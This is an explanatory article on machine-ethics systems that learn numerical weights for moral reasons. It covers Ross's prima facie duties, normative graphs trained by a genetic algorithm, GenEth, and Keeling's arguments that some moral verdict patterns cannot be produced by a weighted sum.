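# Risks and limitations of learning moral decisions from weighted reasons

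## Moral reasons, their weights and what a machine learns about them

A weighted-reason system is a computer program that treats a moral decision as a set of reasons for and against each option. Each reason has a number for how strongly it counts. The program combines these numbers into a total for each option and selects the option with the highest total. Some versions estimate the numbers from cases that people have already judged, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and then apply them to new cases. The underlying idea comes from moral philosophy and is older than the electronic computer. Researchers have built prototypes for elder care, assisted driving and organ allocation.

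### Ross and the conflict of duties

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. It differs from a reason that merely explains something, as ice explains why a car skidded. Having promised to do something is a normative reason to do it, and somebody's need for help is a normative reason to help them. Deciding what to do becomes harder when these reasons favor different actions.

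In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) considered a case in which you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but can bring relief to the victims of an accident only by missing the appointment. Ross had no doubt that you may break the promise, but he disagreed with G. E. Moore's explanation that helping produces more good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would yield 1,000 units of good, while another act would yield 1,001 units for someone to whom you have promised nothing. On Moore's view, you ought to break the promise for the sake of a single unit. Ross thought that hardly anyone, on reflection, believes this. He thought Kant had made the opposite mistake by holding that duties such as promise-keeping never give way to a duty such as relieving distress.

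Ross's account rests on the idea of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it your duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Ross apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may be illusory, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. He listed seven such duties, without claiming that the list was complete: keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning services, seeing that happiness goes to those who merit it, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties. It also reports that some interpreters take a prima facie duty to be simply a moral reason for or against an act. Ross scholars dispute this reading, but people who build weighted-reason systems have adopted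 it.

An outweighed duty does not disappear. Ross observed that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and owes some amends to the person they promised. He compared competing duties to physical forces acting on a body, which together determine how it moves. Similarly, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

Ross gave these duties no numerical weights, and he saw no general rules for comparing their stringency. He said that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude are very stringent, and for the rest he relied on Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. A table of learned weights is the kind of general rule Ross could not find, so the engineering project is considerably more ambitious than his theory.

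### The balance scale and its vocabulary

The usual picture of weighing reasons is a scale with two pans. Reasons for an action go in one pan and reasons against it in the other, and the heavier side settles what to do. Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons*, a book-length study of the metaphor, uses the case of Javon, who has promised to drive a friend to the airport. Javon may cancel at the last minute to rush a child to hospital, but not because the petrol would cost two cents more than expected. The weight of a reason is how strongly it counts, and the difference in weight between a child's life and two cents explains why the verdicts differ.

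Tucker also distinguishes *weighting* reasons from *weighing* them, which people conflate in ordinary talk. Weighting means saying how much each reason matters, and weighing means saying how the reasons combine. A person or a program needs both to reach a verdict.

The verdict itself is the action's deontic status: whether it is required, permissible or forbidden, all things considered. The rule that leads from the weights to the verdict is the aggregation rule, most often a sum. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, use the plainest version:

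total of an option = weights of the reasons for it − weights of the reasons against it

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total. It is required if it is the only permissible option, and forbidden if another option has a higher total. If the promise to the friend has a weight of 2 and the victims' need has a weight of 6 (both figures are invented), helping the victims is required because its total is higher by 4. If both reasons had a weight of 4, either option would be permissible.

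Some facts matter to a decision without being reasons themselves. If the friend rings to say that you need not come, this release cancels the promise and reduces its weight to zero, but it is not itself a reason to help anybody. A fact that cancels a reason in this way is an undercutter. A modifier only changes a reason's strength. An amplifier increases it, as having given your word solemnly might, and an attenuator reduces it, as having given your word in passing might. A reason's default weight is its strength before other facts affect it, and its final weight is its strength after all the facts of the case are taken into account. Holists about reasons go further and allow that a fact which favours an act in one context may count against it in another, or not count at all.

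### What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics studies how machines behave toward people and other machines, and much of the work in the field tries to build programs and robots that act in ethically acceptable ways. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched for systems that focus mainly on ethical behaviour and found 48, described in 49 papers. They repeat the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is ethical only implicitly, because its designers made it safe. An explicit ethical agent, such as a weighted-reason system, has moral premises in its programming or reasoning.

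*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three possible reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. Some decisions come too fast for a human, as when a self-driving car is about to hit someone. Others, like the choice of each online advertisement, are too small for a human to make individually, though together they may matter a lot. Still others involve a calculation that people cannot do, and kidney exchange is one of these. Patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another, and finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is a hard computational problem. Whoever writes the program that solves it must also either decide whether some patients come before others or leave that question undecided.

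Since a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, the field has sorted its methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

In a top-down system, people write the moral rules by hand, usually in a logical language. One early example encoded different ethical systems' rules about lying. Anyone with the training can read such a program and see why it gave the answer it did. But according to Alcaraz and colleagues, the designers must foresee all the ways context might matter. Freedman and colleagues add that the designers must first pick a moral theory, when ethicists support many and it is hard to justify insisting on one. They also argue that the theories are too vague to program.

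A bottom-up system learns from data. Delphi, a neural network trained on moral judgements in ordinary English, handles new situations impressively well, but it is hard to establish what such a network has learned or to make its answers understandable. A related approach, reinforcement learning, trains a program by rewarding it for good outcomes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that this approach has become a trend in machine ethics and has pushed the philosophical literature aside. They object that an agent trained by human feedback can offer no real justification for an action except that it maximised the reward.

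Hybrids combine a readable structure that people write with some quantity that a program learns. Weighted-reason systems that learn are hybrids.

### What people write and what the program learns

Such a system needs a list of the reasons that can bear on a decision, a weight for each reason, and a rule for combining the weights. Usually, people write the list and choose the rule, and the program learns the weights. People also supply the judged cases, and somebody has to describe every case, old or new, in the terms of the list before the program can use it. Alcaraz and colleagues state that their method starts from cases already broken down into reasons, and they suggest professional ethicists as one possible source of such cases.

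GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, is the best-known early hybrid. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth* how ethicists score each of two actions on a set of duties, using whole numbers for how far the action satisfies or violates each duty, and state which action is right. The program then searches for the most general principle that fits all their answers. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) traces the Andersons' work back to Ross's prima facie duties. Strictly speaking, GenEth's principles consist of thresholds rather than learned weights, such as how much better one action must do than the other on staying in lane.

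Normative graphs, which Alcaraz and colleagues presented in 2024, are closest to the philosophers' account. A normative graph is a diagram that shows which options, reasons, modifiers and undercutters act on which others. People draw the diagram, and a search procedure modelled on natural selection looks for default weights that reproduce the known verdicts.

The third branch of the family grew out of preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between described cases to infer what they value and how much. Here the "reasons" are features of the people affected, and the program fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of those features. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people recruited online to choose between imaginary kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They estimated a score for each type of patient both directly and as a weighted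 sum of the three attributes. Unusually, they chose the attributes by asking 100 other people which ones a kidney policy morally ought to consider, then keeping the three most popular categories. Whether a patient has dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions against 44 for general health, so they left it out.

Researchers have applied the same technique on a much larger scale to traffic dilemmas. Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to learn a linear model of each voter's preferences. They then combined the models so that the modelled voters could in effect vote on a new dilemma. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) breaks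 the website's characters down into abstract features such as *young*, *old* or *doctor* and gives each feature a weight. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the method, fitting 24 weights to the answers from each of 137 countries.

The word "weight" has two somewhat different meanings. In a normative graph, it means how much a reason counts morally, while in a model of people's choices, it means how strongly a feature sways those choices. Inferring moral weight from influence on choices requires a further argument.

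### The case for weighted reasons

The advantage people mention most is that they can inspect the parts of such a system. An engineer can open a normative graph, find the reason labelled as a promise, and see its weight. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth can report how two options compared on each ethical feature and which principle settled the choice. Anderson and Anderson note that one can also trace a clause of the principle to the cases it came from and the ethicists who judged them. A hospital or court could therefore dispute a specific part of the reasoning behind a decision, which it could not do with Delphi.

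These systems can also learn from few examples, because people supply the structure and the system has only to learn the numbers or thresholds. GenEth derived a three-clause principle for assisted driving from four cases. Alcaraz and colleagues trained their program on 200 cases involving up to 50 reasons, modifiers and undercutters, and it then gave the correct verdict in roughly nine out of ten new cases. A computer had generated all the cases from a known set of weights, so the result shows that the procedure can recover verdicts when a true set of weights determines them. It leaves open whether such weights determine human moral judgements. Alcaraz and colleagues say that their framework is not ready for real-world use, and Freedman and colleagues likewise advise against using their kidney-allocation weights in practice.

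Some researchers also hope to avoid committing to one moral theory. Noothigattu and colleagues observe that ethicists have debated the true principles for centuries without agreeing, and propose aggregating people's opinions instead. The other approach is to find a format that the rival theories share. Knoks and Slavkovik report that philosophers widely accept that reasons for and against, together with a few deontic notions such as *required*, are enough to capture the common structure of most ethical theories. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, can treat the consequences as reasons and their severity as the weight. A follower of Ross can weigh seven kinds of reason on the same scale.

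Not every moral theory fits the format of weighted reasons. Tucker points out that under standard rule utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends only on whether it breaks the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, so no reasons are weighed. Even when theories share the format, a system that uses it is not neutral between them. By Alcaraz and colleagues' own account, moral theories disagree mainly about which facts are reasons. In most of these systems, people specify those reasons by hand.

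## From judged cases to weights: one system step by step

Alcaraz and two colleagues presented their system of normative graphs in October 2024. They believe it is the first faithful formal version of the philosophers' scale. It is also simple enough to work through by hand.

### The graph and the cake

Each entry in a normative graph has four parts: a fact, the thing the fact bears on, a default weight of zero or more, and a label for the kind of influence. A reason bears on an option, and its label is "for" or "against". Amplifiers, attenuators and undercutters bear on another entry, which may itself be a modifier or an undercutter. For example, if a friend releases you from a promise, the release undercuts the promise. But if the friend released you only because you lied about being ill, the lie undercuts the release, and the promise counts again.

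The graph must be finite, and its influences must never run in a circle. Alcaraz and colleagues take both conditions from the philosophical literature, where philosophers mostly assume them without saying so. The conditions also make the arithmetic possible, because the program can start with the entries that nothing else acts on, whose final weight is their default weight, and work from there to the reasons and then the options.

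The researchers' running example, for which they made up all the weights, concerns a piece of cake. Your mother gave it to you yesterday and made you promise to eat it. Now you are on a video call with her, with the cake in front of you and your hungry niece beside you. Earlier today, your niece stole a toy from another child. Your only options are to eat the cake or give it to her. Later, it turns out that your niece regrets the theft, and your mother sees how hungry she looks and releases you from the promise.

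| Fact | Effect | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | for eating | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | for eating | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | for giving | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | for giving | 2 |
| She stole a toy | against giving | 3 |
| She regrets the theft | weakens the theft as a reason | 2 |
| Your mother releases you | cancels the promise | 3 |

With the five reasons alone, eating scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you are required to eat the cake in front of a hungry child. The regret then reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and the release reduces the weight of the promise to 0. Eating now scores 2 and giving scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you are required to give the cake away.

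If we remove the release but keep the regret, the promise counts for 2 again, both options score 4, and either is permissible. This tie matters later because the slightest change to any one of the remaining weights would break it and make one option required.

The same graph covers other variants if you leave out the entries that do not apply. If the niece never stole anything and the release is still in place, giving wins by 5 to 2. If she is a thief but not hungry, eating wins by 2 to 1. Every "case" in this system is such a selection from one large graph.

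### Four formulas for the final weight

Subtracting the regret from the theft is only one way to apply a modifier. Alcaraz and colleagues define four, which they label f1 to f4. Let w be an entry's default weight, A the sum of the final weights of its amplifiers, and B the same sum for its attenuators. Let u be 0 if any undercutter with a positive final weight acts on the entry, and 1 otherwise. The final weight is then one of the following:

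f1 (additive) = u × max(0, w + A − B)

f2 (multiplicative) = u × w × [product of (1 + a) over all amplifiers] ÷ [product of (1 + b) over all attenuators]

f3 (mixed) = u × w × (1 + A) ÷ (1 + B)

f4 (mixed) = u × w × (1 + A − B) if A is at least B, and u × w ÷ (1 + B − A) if it is not

In f2, a and b stand for the final weights of the individual amplifiers and attenuators.

In the cake example, all four functions give the theft a final weight of 1, which is 3 − 2 under f1 and 3 ÷ (1 + 2) under the others, so the example gives no grounds for choosing between them. They give different results when a reason has several modifiers. A reason of weight 3 with two amplifiers of weight 2 each has a final weight of 7 under f1, 27 under f2, and 15 under f3 and f4. With two attenuators of weight 2 instead, its final weight is 0 under f1, 1/3 under f2, and 0.6 under f3 and f4.

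Under the additive formula, enough attenuators can wipe out a reason, while under the other three something always remains. Suppose the niece regrets the theft and has also returned the toy. Whoever picks the formula decides whether the theft should then count for a little or for nothing, which is a moral question. Alcaraz and colleagues admit that each formula may look arbitrary on its own. They defend their approach with an experiment in which learning with a different formula from the one used to generate the data reduced accuracy only a little.

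None of the formulas can make a weight negative, so a modifier cannot turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. An undercutter's own weight hardly matters, since a release with weight 0.1 would cancel the promise as completely as one with weight 3.

### Adding up

The system turns the final weights into a verdict using the sum described earlier. Alcaraz and colleagues call this sum the simplest aggregation rule they could think of. They cite Tucker among the philosophers who defend it and Keeling as a critic.

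Knoks, Shao and colleagues, in *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, define six rules for deciding whether an act is required, forbidden or optional. Suppose there are two reasons for an act, each of weight 2, and one reason against it, of weight 3. Adding or multiplying the weights on each side makes the act required, by 4 to 3. Comparing only the heaviest reason on each side makes it forbidden, as does adding after discarding every reason of weight 2 or less. A fifth rule makes the act optional because neither side has more than twice the weight of the other. The last rule ignores reasons against the act. It requires the act if the reasons for it total more than 100 and forbids it otherwise, so here the act is forbidden. The same three weights can thus lead to any of the three verdicts, and in the learning system people choose the rule before learning starts.

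### How the program finds the weights

For training, the program receives the large graph without its numbers, together with a set of judged cases. Each case lists the facts that hold, the options, and which options are permissible. Suppose one case contains all seven facts about the cake, and the verdict is that you must give it away. This implies only that the niece's hunger plus her pleasure, minus whatever remains of the theft, outweighs your own pleasure. Very many sets of weights satisfy this inequality, and each further case rules some of them out.

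The program guesses weights and improves them with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection, instead of solving these inequalities. It starts with ten candidate weightings, each a list with one number between 0 and 5 for every entry in the graph. Every number starts at 2.5.

The program scores each candidate's fitness as the number of training cases it reproduces. A case counts only if the candidate yields exactly the permissible options in the recorded verdict, so tied options must have exactly equal totals. Fitter candidates are more likely to survive, and some of the best pass into the next generation unchanged.

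Crossover replaces 40% of the population. The program cuts two parent lists at the same place and swaps the ends, so each of the two children gets numbers from both parents. Mutation then replaces one randomly chosen number in a list with a random value between 0 and 5. All ten candidates start out identical, so crossover changes nothing at first, and all the early variety comes from mutation. Replacing a number outright, instead of changing it slightly, helps the search escape a weighting that no small change can improve even though better ones exist.

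The search stops when a candidate reproduces every training case or after 100 generations, and returns the best candidate found. With ten candidates per generation, it tries at most about a thousand weightings, a tiny sample of the possible settings for 50 numbers. Alcaraz and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because it needs little data and little prior knowledge of the problem, and they expect other search methods would work too.

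### How accurate it is on artificial cases

The main experiment tested how accuracy changes as the graph grows. A computer generated a random graph with five options and between 5 and 100 considerations (reasons, modifiers and undercutters combined). It drew 500 random cases from this graph, calculated the correct verdicts with the additive formula, and then deleted the weights. The program trained on 200 of the cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs per graph size.

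The accuracy of roughly nine out of ten mentioned earlier was for 50 considerations. With 100, the program still got well above 80% of the unseen cases right. Some decline was inevitable, because the 200 training cases cover an ever smaller share of the possible ones. A graph of 50 considerations, all of them reasons, already allows 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. In a two-page summary for a talk in November 2024, Alcaraz and colleagues put the accuracy at 95% or more under reasonable circumstances, but with 50 considerations the additive formula did not reach that level on its own data.

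These are good results for such a short search, although the same formula got 62% right when every entry had the same weight and the program learned nothing. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. At 90% accuracy, about 30 of the 300 test cases in each run are wrong, and wrongly breaking a tie counts the same as forbidding an act that has overwhelming reasons in its favour. Anyone thinking of using such a system would want to know which of these errors it makes.

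### GenEth: principles instead of weights

Alcaraz and colleagues regard GenEth as the system closest to theirs. Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that must take control from its driver or leave the driver in charge. An ethicist scores both actions on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

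In one case the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0), and the ethicist prefers taking control. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Taking control is two points better on lane-keeping and two points worse on autonomy.

GenEth then applies inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. The subtracted scores are a positive example, and reversing their signs gives a negative one. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it accepts everything, and raises the minimum score differences until the principle rejects every negative example. If the principle then also rejects a positive example, GenEth adds an alternative clause that accepts it.

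In the first driving case, a driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. From this case alone, GenEth derives a rule that the preferable action may be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. The case of the weaving driver conflicts with this rule, because the right action there is 2 points worse on autonomy. After both cases, the rule is that an action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy, or if it is at least 1 point better on lane-keeping.

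The system learns five clauses from six cases. One clause favours the action that keeps better to the speed limit, provided that action is no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm. This condition allows the car to leave the driver alone when they are speeding to a hospital with a passenger.

A principle like this is easier to read than a column of weights, but it can go badly wrong just outside its training cases. Under the five clauses, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on either lane-keeping or preventing harm, whatever else it involves. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take over and hold the lane, each action comes out as preferable to the other, which in GenEth's terms means that they are equally good. None of the six training cases set lane-keeping against somebody's safety, so the program had no examples showing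 which matters more. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the principle does not cover everything one might expect of a driving system, and they expect more cases to refine it. A weighted sum is less prone to this fault because it produces a tie only when the totals are exactly equal.

The two systems also handle contradictory judgements differently. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, no principle can fit both. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must then name a further feature that separates the cases or score the existing features over a wider range. The genetic algorithm fails to reproduce one of the two verdicts but still returns a set of weights. Alcaraz and colleagues count this as an advantage because real judgements are rarely consistent, and in their tests the program coped well with deliberately corrupted verdicts. But an ethicist using GenEth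 learns that the description of the cases is missing something, while someone using the genetic algorithm sees only a training score below 100%, which could also mean that the search was unfinished.

The representations also have different strengths. In GenEth every consideration is of the same type, so it cannot directly express that a release cancels a promise, but its scores record how far an action satisfies or violates a duty in each case. In a normative graph a fact either holds or does not, so a starving niece and a slightly hungry one need separate entries.

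Anderson and Anderson checked their principles against human judgement by putting 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. The most disputed area was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

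The result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had been trained on, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Still, GenEth was tested against the answers of human ethicists, and the normative-graph system has not been.

### What people supply, and the missing test

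In the normative-graph system, the program learns one column of numbers and people supply everything else, including the formula for final weights and the links between modifiers and reasons. Alcaraz and colleagues call their proposal a partial answer to the problem of acquiring moral information, and they rely on existing methods, such as GenEth's consultation of experts, for the structure and the verdicts. They think a single graph could represent all the traffic dilemmas on the Moral Machine website, though assigning the weights would not be straightforward.

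The paper is less clear about whether the system is ready for use. In discussing the experiments, the researchers write that the approach can be applied to real-world problems once the structure is in place. But in their ethical statement, mentioned earlier, they warn that the system is not ready for real-world use and that they have not tested it on real-world data. They ask for extensive tests first, and for a robust culture of accountability, because organisations have used algorithms to avoid responsibility for decisions. The warning fits the evidence better, since every graph in the experiments was random and none described an actual moral problem.

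As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the system on real cases. Two of its three creators have since discussed it in doctoral theses. Streit (2024), in *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, develops the philosophical model further and analyses the learning system's accuracy and robustness, but the abstract does not mention real cases. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, discusses the 2024 paper as related work but does not test the system again. Alcaraz also notes that some approaches in this line of research take moral values or reasons as given and do not address how to obtain them.

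Alcaraz's thesis does include an experiment on real human choices, but it tests a different method, ARIA, which uses no weights. ARIA learns which facts defeat a conclusion and which facts defeat those in turn, the kind of structure that people have to draw by hand for a normative graph. Alcaraz tried it on 200 Moral Machine dilemmas, simplified to five attributes, such as whether one outcome harms more children than the other and whether the people spared were crossing legally. The resulting graph predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data. This is encouraging for the part of the problem that the 2024 paper leaves to experts, but the experiment covered only five attributes and didn't test whether learned weights would match human verdicts.

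Other recent work is theoretical. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalise a version of Tucker's scale in which each reason has two weights, one for making an act permissible and one for making its alternatives impermissible. They prove when different definitions of permissibility coincide, but take the weights as given. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss whether the reward that a reinforcement-learning program receives could stand for a moral reason. They argue that promises, harms and other reasons differ in kind, so one should expect a reason to be more than a number that can always be added to other numbers. This objection also applies to systems that add weights, including the one Knoks built with two others.

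## Moral verdicts that a sum of weights cannot produce

Knoks and Slavkovik have a general doubt about adding up reasons. The philosopher Geoff Keeling makes the narrower objection that, for some patterns of verdicts, no set of weights produces the right sums. Anyone can check this with school algebra. It is a worse problem than having the wrong weights, because more training cases can correct wrong weights but cannot help when no correct ones exist.

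### Exactly one of two factors

Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, imagines a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It has one switch in London and one in Chicago, and it detonates only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch at midnight, and guards will try to stop them. If exactly one villain gets past the guards, we ought to panic. If both do, the switches match again and the bomb doesn't detonate.

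Keeling scores each factor as 1 if it obtains and −1 if it does not. Let v be the weight of the London villain's success and w the weight of the Chicago villain's. We ought to panic if the weighted sum is at least zero, so the two harmless situations must satisfy:

both get through: v + w < 0

neither gets through: −v − w < 0

Adding the two lines gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. The proof is much the same if the sum must be strictly above zero. The two dangerous situations then require v − w > 0 and w − v > 0, which add up to 0 > 0.

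Scoring an absent factor as 0 and adding a constant reason for staying calm, of weight c, doesn't help. Either villain alone must justify panic, so v and w are both greater than c. With no villain, staying calm must be at least as well supported as panicking, so c is at least 0. But then v + w is more than 2c, and so more than c, which means the sum still wrongly favors panic when both get through.

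Keeling notes that this is an old problem in machine learning, citing Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book. If we draw the four situations as the corners of a square, any weighted sum corresponds to a straight line with "panic" on one side and "stay calm" on the other. The two panic corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

Keeling does not think that such cases refute the additive view. Its defenders can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain gets through. Or they can call the villain's getting through a derivative reason, one that counts only because of something more basic, and say that only basic reasons add up. These are fair replies in philosophy, but if a system's list of reasons includes "the bomb will go off", a person or another program still has to work that out from the switches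 before the system can apply the weights.

### When either is enough and when both are needed

Keeling's main argument uses more ordinary patterns. Suppose you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people if you had plenty, and you now pass somebody who needs it. Giving would keep the promise and be kind, and either reason would be enough. In another case, a court asks you to confirm that you saw the defendant plotting against the state. You ought to confirm it only if doing so is both honest and just. It would be dishonest if you saw nothing, and it might be unjust if the state is illegitimate and the defendant had good cause.

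With the 1 and −1 scoring, no single threshold handles both the pattern where either factor is enough and the pattern where both are needed. If the two factors have equal weight, one present and one absent total zero, which must count as enough in the first pattern but not in the second. Unequal weights don't solve this. If zero is not enough, the "either" pattern requires v − w > 0 and w − v > 0. If zero is enough, the "both" pattern requires v − w < 0 and w − v < 0. Neither pair of inequalities can hold, because v − w and w − v always sum to zero.

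Keeling argues that denying that one of the patterns ever occurs has serious drawbacks. Without the "either" pattern, something would have to prevent two sufficient reasons from ever occurring together. Without the "both" pattern, there would be little point in adding weights, because checking whether any single reason suffices would be simpler.

The scoring is more open to objection. It treats the absence of a reason as an equal and opposite reason, so never having promised your grandmother anything would count against giving as strongly as the promise counts for it. That is hard to believe, and in a normative graph a fact that does not hold contributes nothing. Keeling also considers scoring absent facts as zero and shows that this covers the "either" pattern but not the "both" pattern. If neither factor alone brings the total above zero, neither weight is positive, so their sum cannot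 be positive.

With a constant opposing reason, a sum of weights can represent cases where either of two reasons is enough and cases where both are needed. If each reason has a weight of 10, either one outweighs a constant of 5, but only the two together outweigh a constant of 15. The table shows which patterns each version can express.

| Scoring and rule | Either is enough | Both are needed | Exactly one |
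|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1, total above zero | no | yes | no |
| 1 and −1, total at least zero | yes | no | no |
| 1 and 0, total above zero | yes | no | no |
| 1 and 0, total at least zero | no | no | no |
| 1 and 0, with a constant fitted to the case | yes | yes | no |

Keeling concedes in a footnote that the constant avoids the problem when absent factors score 0, but still objects to using one. Nothing in our deliberation seems to correspond to the constant, so it looks like one reason too many. It also has to differ between the two patterns, and we cannot say that it is large because both factors are needed, since its size is supposed to explain why they are.

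Letting the threshold vary instead is circular in the same way. Keeling uses two bank robbery cases to argue against ranking the reasons to break ties. Both cases involve the same two possible facts, that you saw the first defendant enter the bank and that you saw the second. If the court asks whether you saw both defendants, you need both facts to say yes, but if it asks whether you saw at least one, you need only one. No ranking of the two facts distinguishes these cases. Keeling also argues that we cannot leave ties to judgement, because a judgement that follows a principle can be replaced by that principle, and one that follows no principle gives an arbitrary verdict.

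The dilemma is a bigger problem for a theory of what makes acts right than for a machine. Real decisions usually involve opposing reasons, such as other uses for the money, and a designer can add them to the graph. The bank cases fit into a single graph if a question about both defendants adds 10 to a constant opposing reason of 5. The graph then gives the right verdicts, but it counts the wording of a lawyer's question as a reason against answering yes. Anyone who inspects the weights to learn what the system treats as important will find an entry that is there only to produce the right verdicts.

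### Undercutters do it if somebody draws them

Undercutters let a normative graph express the "exactly one" pattern, which no plain sum can produce. Suppose each villain's success is a reason to panic with weight 3, and a standing reason to stay calm has weight 1. Suppose also that two undercutters are added, so that the London villain's success cancels the Chicago reason and the Chicago villain's success cancels the London reason. If one villain succeeds, panic wins by 3 to 1. If both succeed, both reasons to panic are cancelled and calm wins by 1 to 0, as it does when neither succeeds. Alcaraz and colleagues do not give this example, but their definitions allow it. The graph has no cycle, because the undercutters act on the reasons and nothing acts on the undercutters.

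However, their program learns only the weights, so if the designer has not drawn the two undercutters, it will not find any weights that fit the bomb cases.

In practice, the designer has to know beforehand which reasons interfere with which. The designer can't include every possible undercutter and rely on the program to switch off the unwanted ones, because only a weight of exactly 0 switches an undercutter off. A program that picks its weights at random will practically never pick 0, so every undercutter would stay in force. A tiny weight makes an attenuator almost harmless, but linking each of 50 reasons to every other would take 2,450 attenuators, each with a weight to learn, and the main experiment had 200 training cases.

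### Compromises that never win

Suppose you have promised a free afternoon to a friend who is moving house, and your sister needs help on the same afternoon. You can give all of it to one of them, or split it and lose some time on the way. Score each option by how far it meets each claim:

| Option | Friend | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| Whole afternoon with the friend | 1 | 0 |
| Whole afternoon with the sister | 0 | 1 |
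| Split | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Many people would split the afternoon, and some would say that you ought to. If the friend's claim has weight a and the sister's has weight b, neither negative, then giving the friend the whole afternoon totals a, giving it to the sister totals b, and splitting it totals 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half their sum, so the split never comes first unless both weights are zero. If the claims are equally strong, it comes last, behind two options that each leave somebody with nothing.

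The same holds for any number of options and reasons. Suppose an option X scores lower on every reason than some average of the other options, as (0.45, 0.45) does against the half-and-half average of the two extremes, (0.5, 0.5). Whatever the weights, that average has a higher total than X. Its total is the average of the other options' totals, so at least one of those options must also have a higher total than X. Conversely, if no average of the other options scores higher than X on every reason, some set of weights gives X a total at least as high as any other option's.

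This is a well-known weakness of weighted sums in optimisation when trade-offs are non-convex, meaning that the options in the middle fall short of the straight line between the extremes. A compromise at (0.5, 0.5), which loses nothing in total, ties if the two claims have equal weight. One at (0.6, 0.6), which gains something, wins if each claim has less than one and a half times the weight of the other. A weighted sum can therefore favour some compromises, but never the many that reduce the total.

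Other rules would choose the split. Judging each option by its worst score gives 0, 0 and 0.45, and multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and about 0.2. Adding the square roots of the scores with equal weights gives 1, 1 and about 1.34, because square roots make the first bit of help count for more than the last. Each rule has its own moral commitments. For example, judging by the worst score alone ranks the split above even an option that scores 1 and 0.44.

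The alternatives to addition do less well when reasons simply hold or do not. Knoks and colleagues compare their six rules by the principles that each satisfies. One principle is that if an act is required, a further reason for it leaves it required. Any rule that satisfies this principle and keeps the reasons' weights fixed fails the bomb case, because the second villain is a further reason to panic. Multiplying the weights can violate the principle. For example, if a reason of weight 3 favors an act and one of weight 2 opposes it, adding a reason of weight 0.5 in favor lowers the product to 1.5 and reverses the verdict. But multiplication still cannot express "exactly one", because logarithms turn products into sums, which cannot express it either.

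Another of their principles is that removing two equal and opposite reasons doesn't change the verdict, just as removing equal weights from both pans of a scale doesn't change which way it tips. Comparing only the heaviest reason on each side violates this principle. If there are reasons of weight 3 and 1 for an act and a reason of weight 3 against it, the heaviest reasons tie and the act is optional. Removing the two 3s leaves only the reason of weight 1 for the act, so the act becomes required.

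### Prohibitions that nothing outweighs

Some people believe that certain acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the benefits. No finite weight can express this, because enough opposing reasons will outweigh it. In the search range that Alcaraz and colleagues used, a prohibition can have a weight of at most 5, so two opposing reasons of weight 3 defeat it. If the prohibition had a weight of 1,000, it would still be defeated by 1,001 opposing reasons of weight 1.

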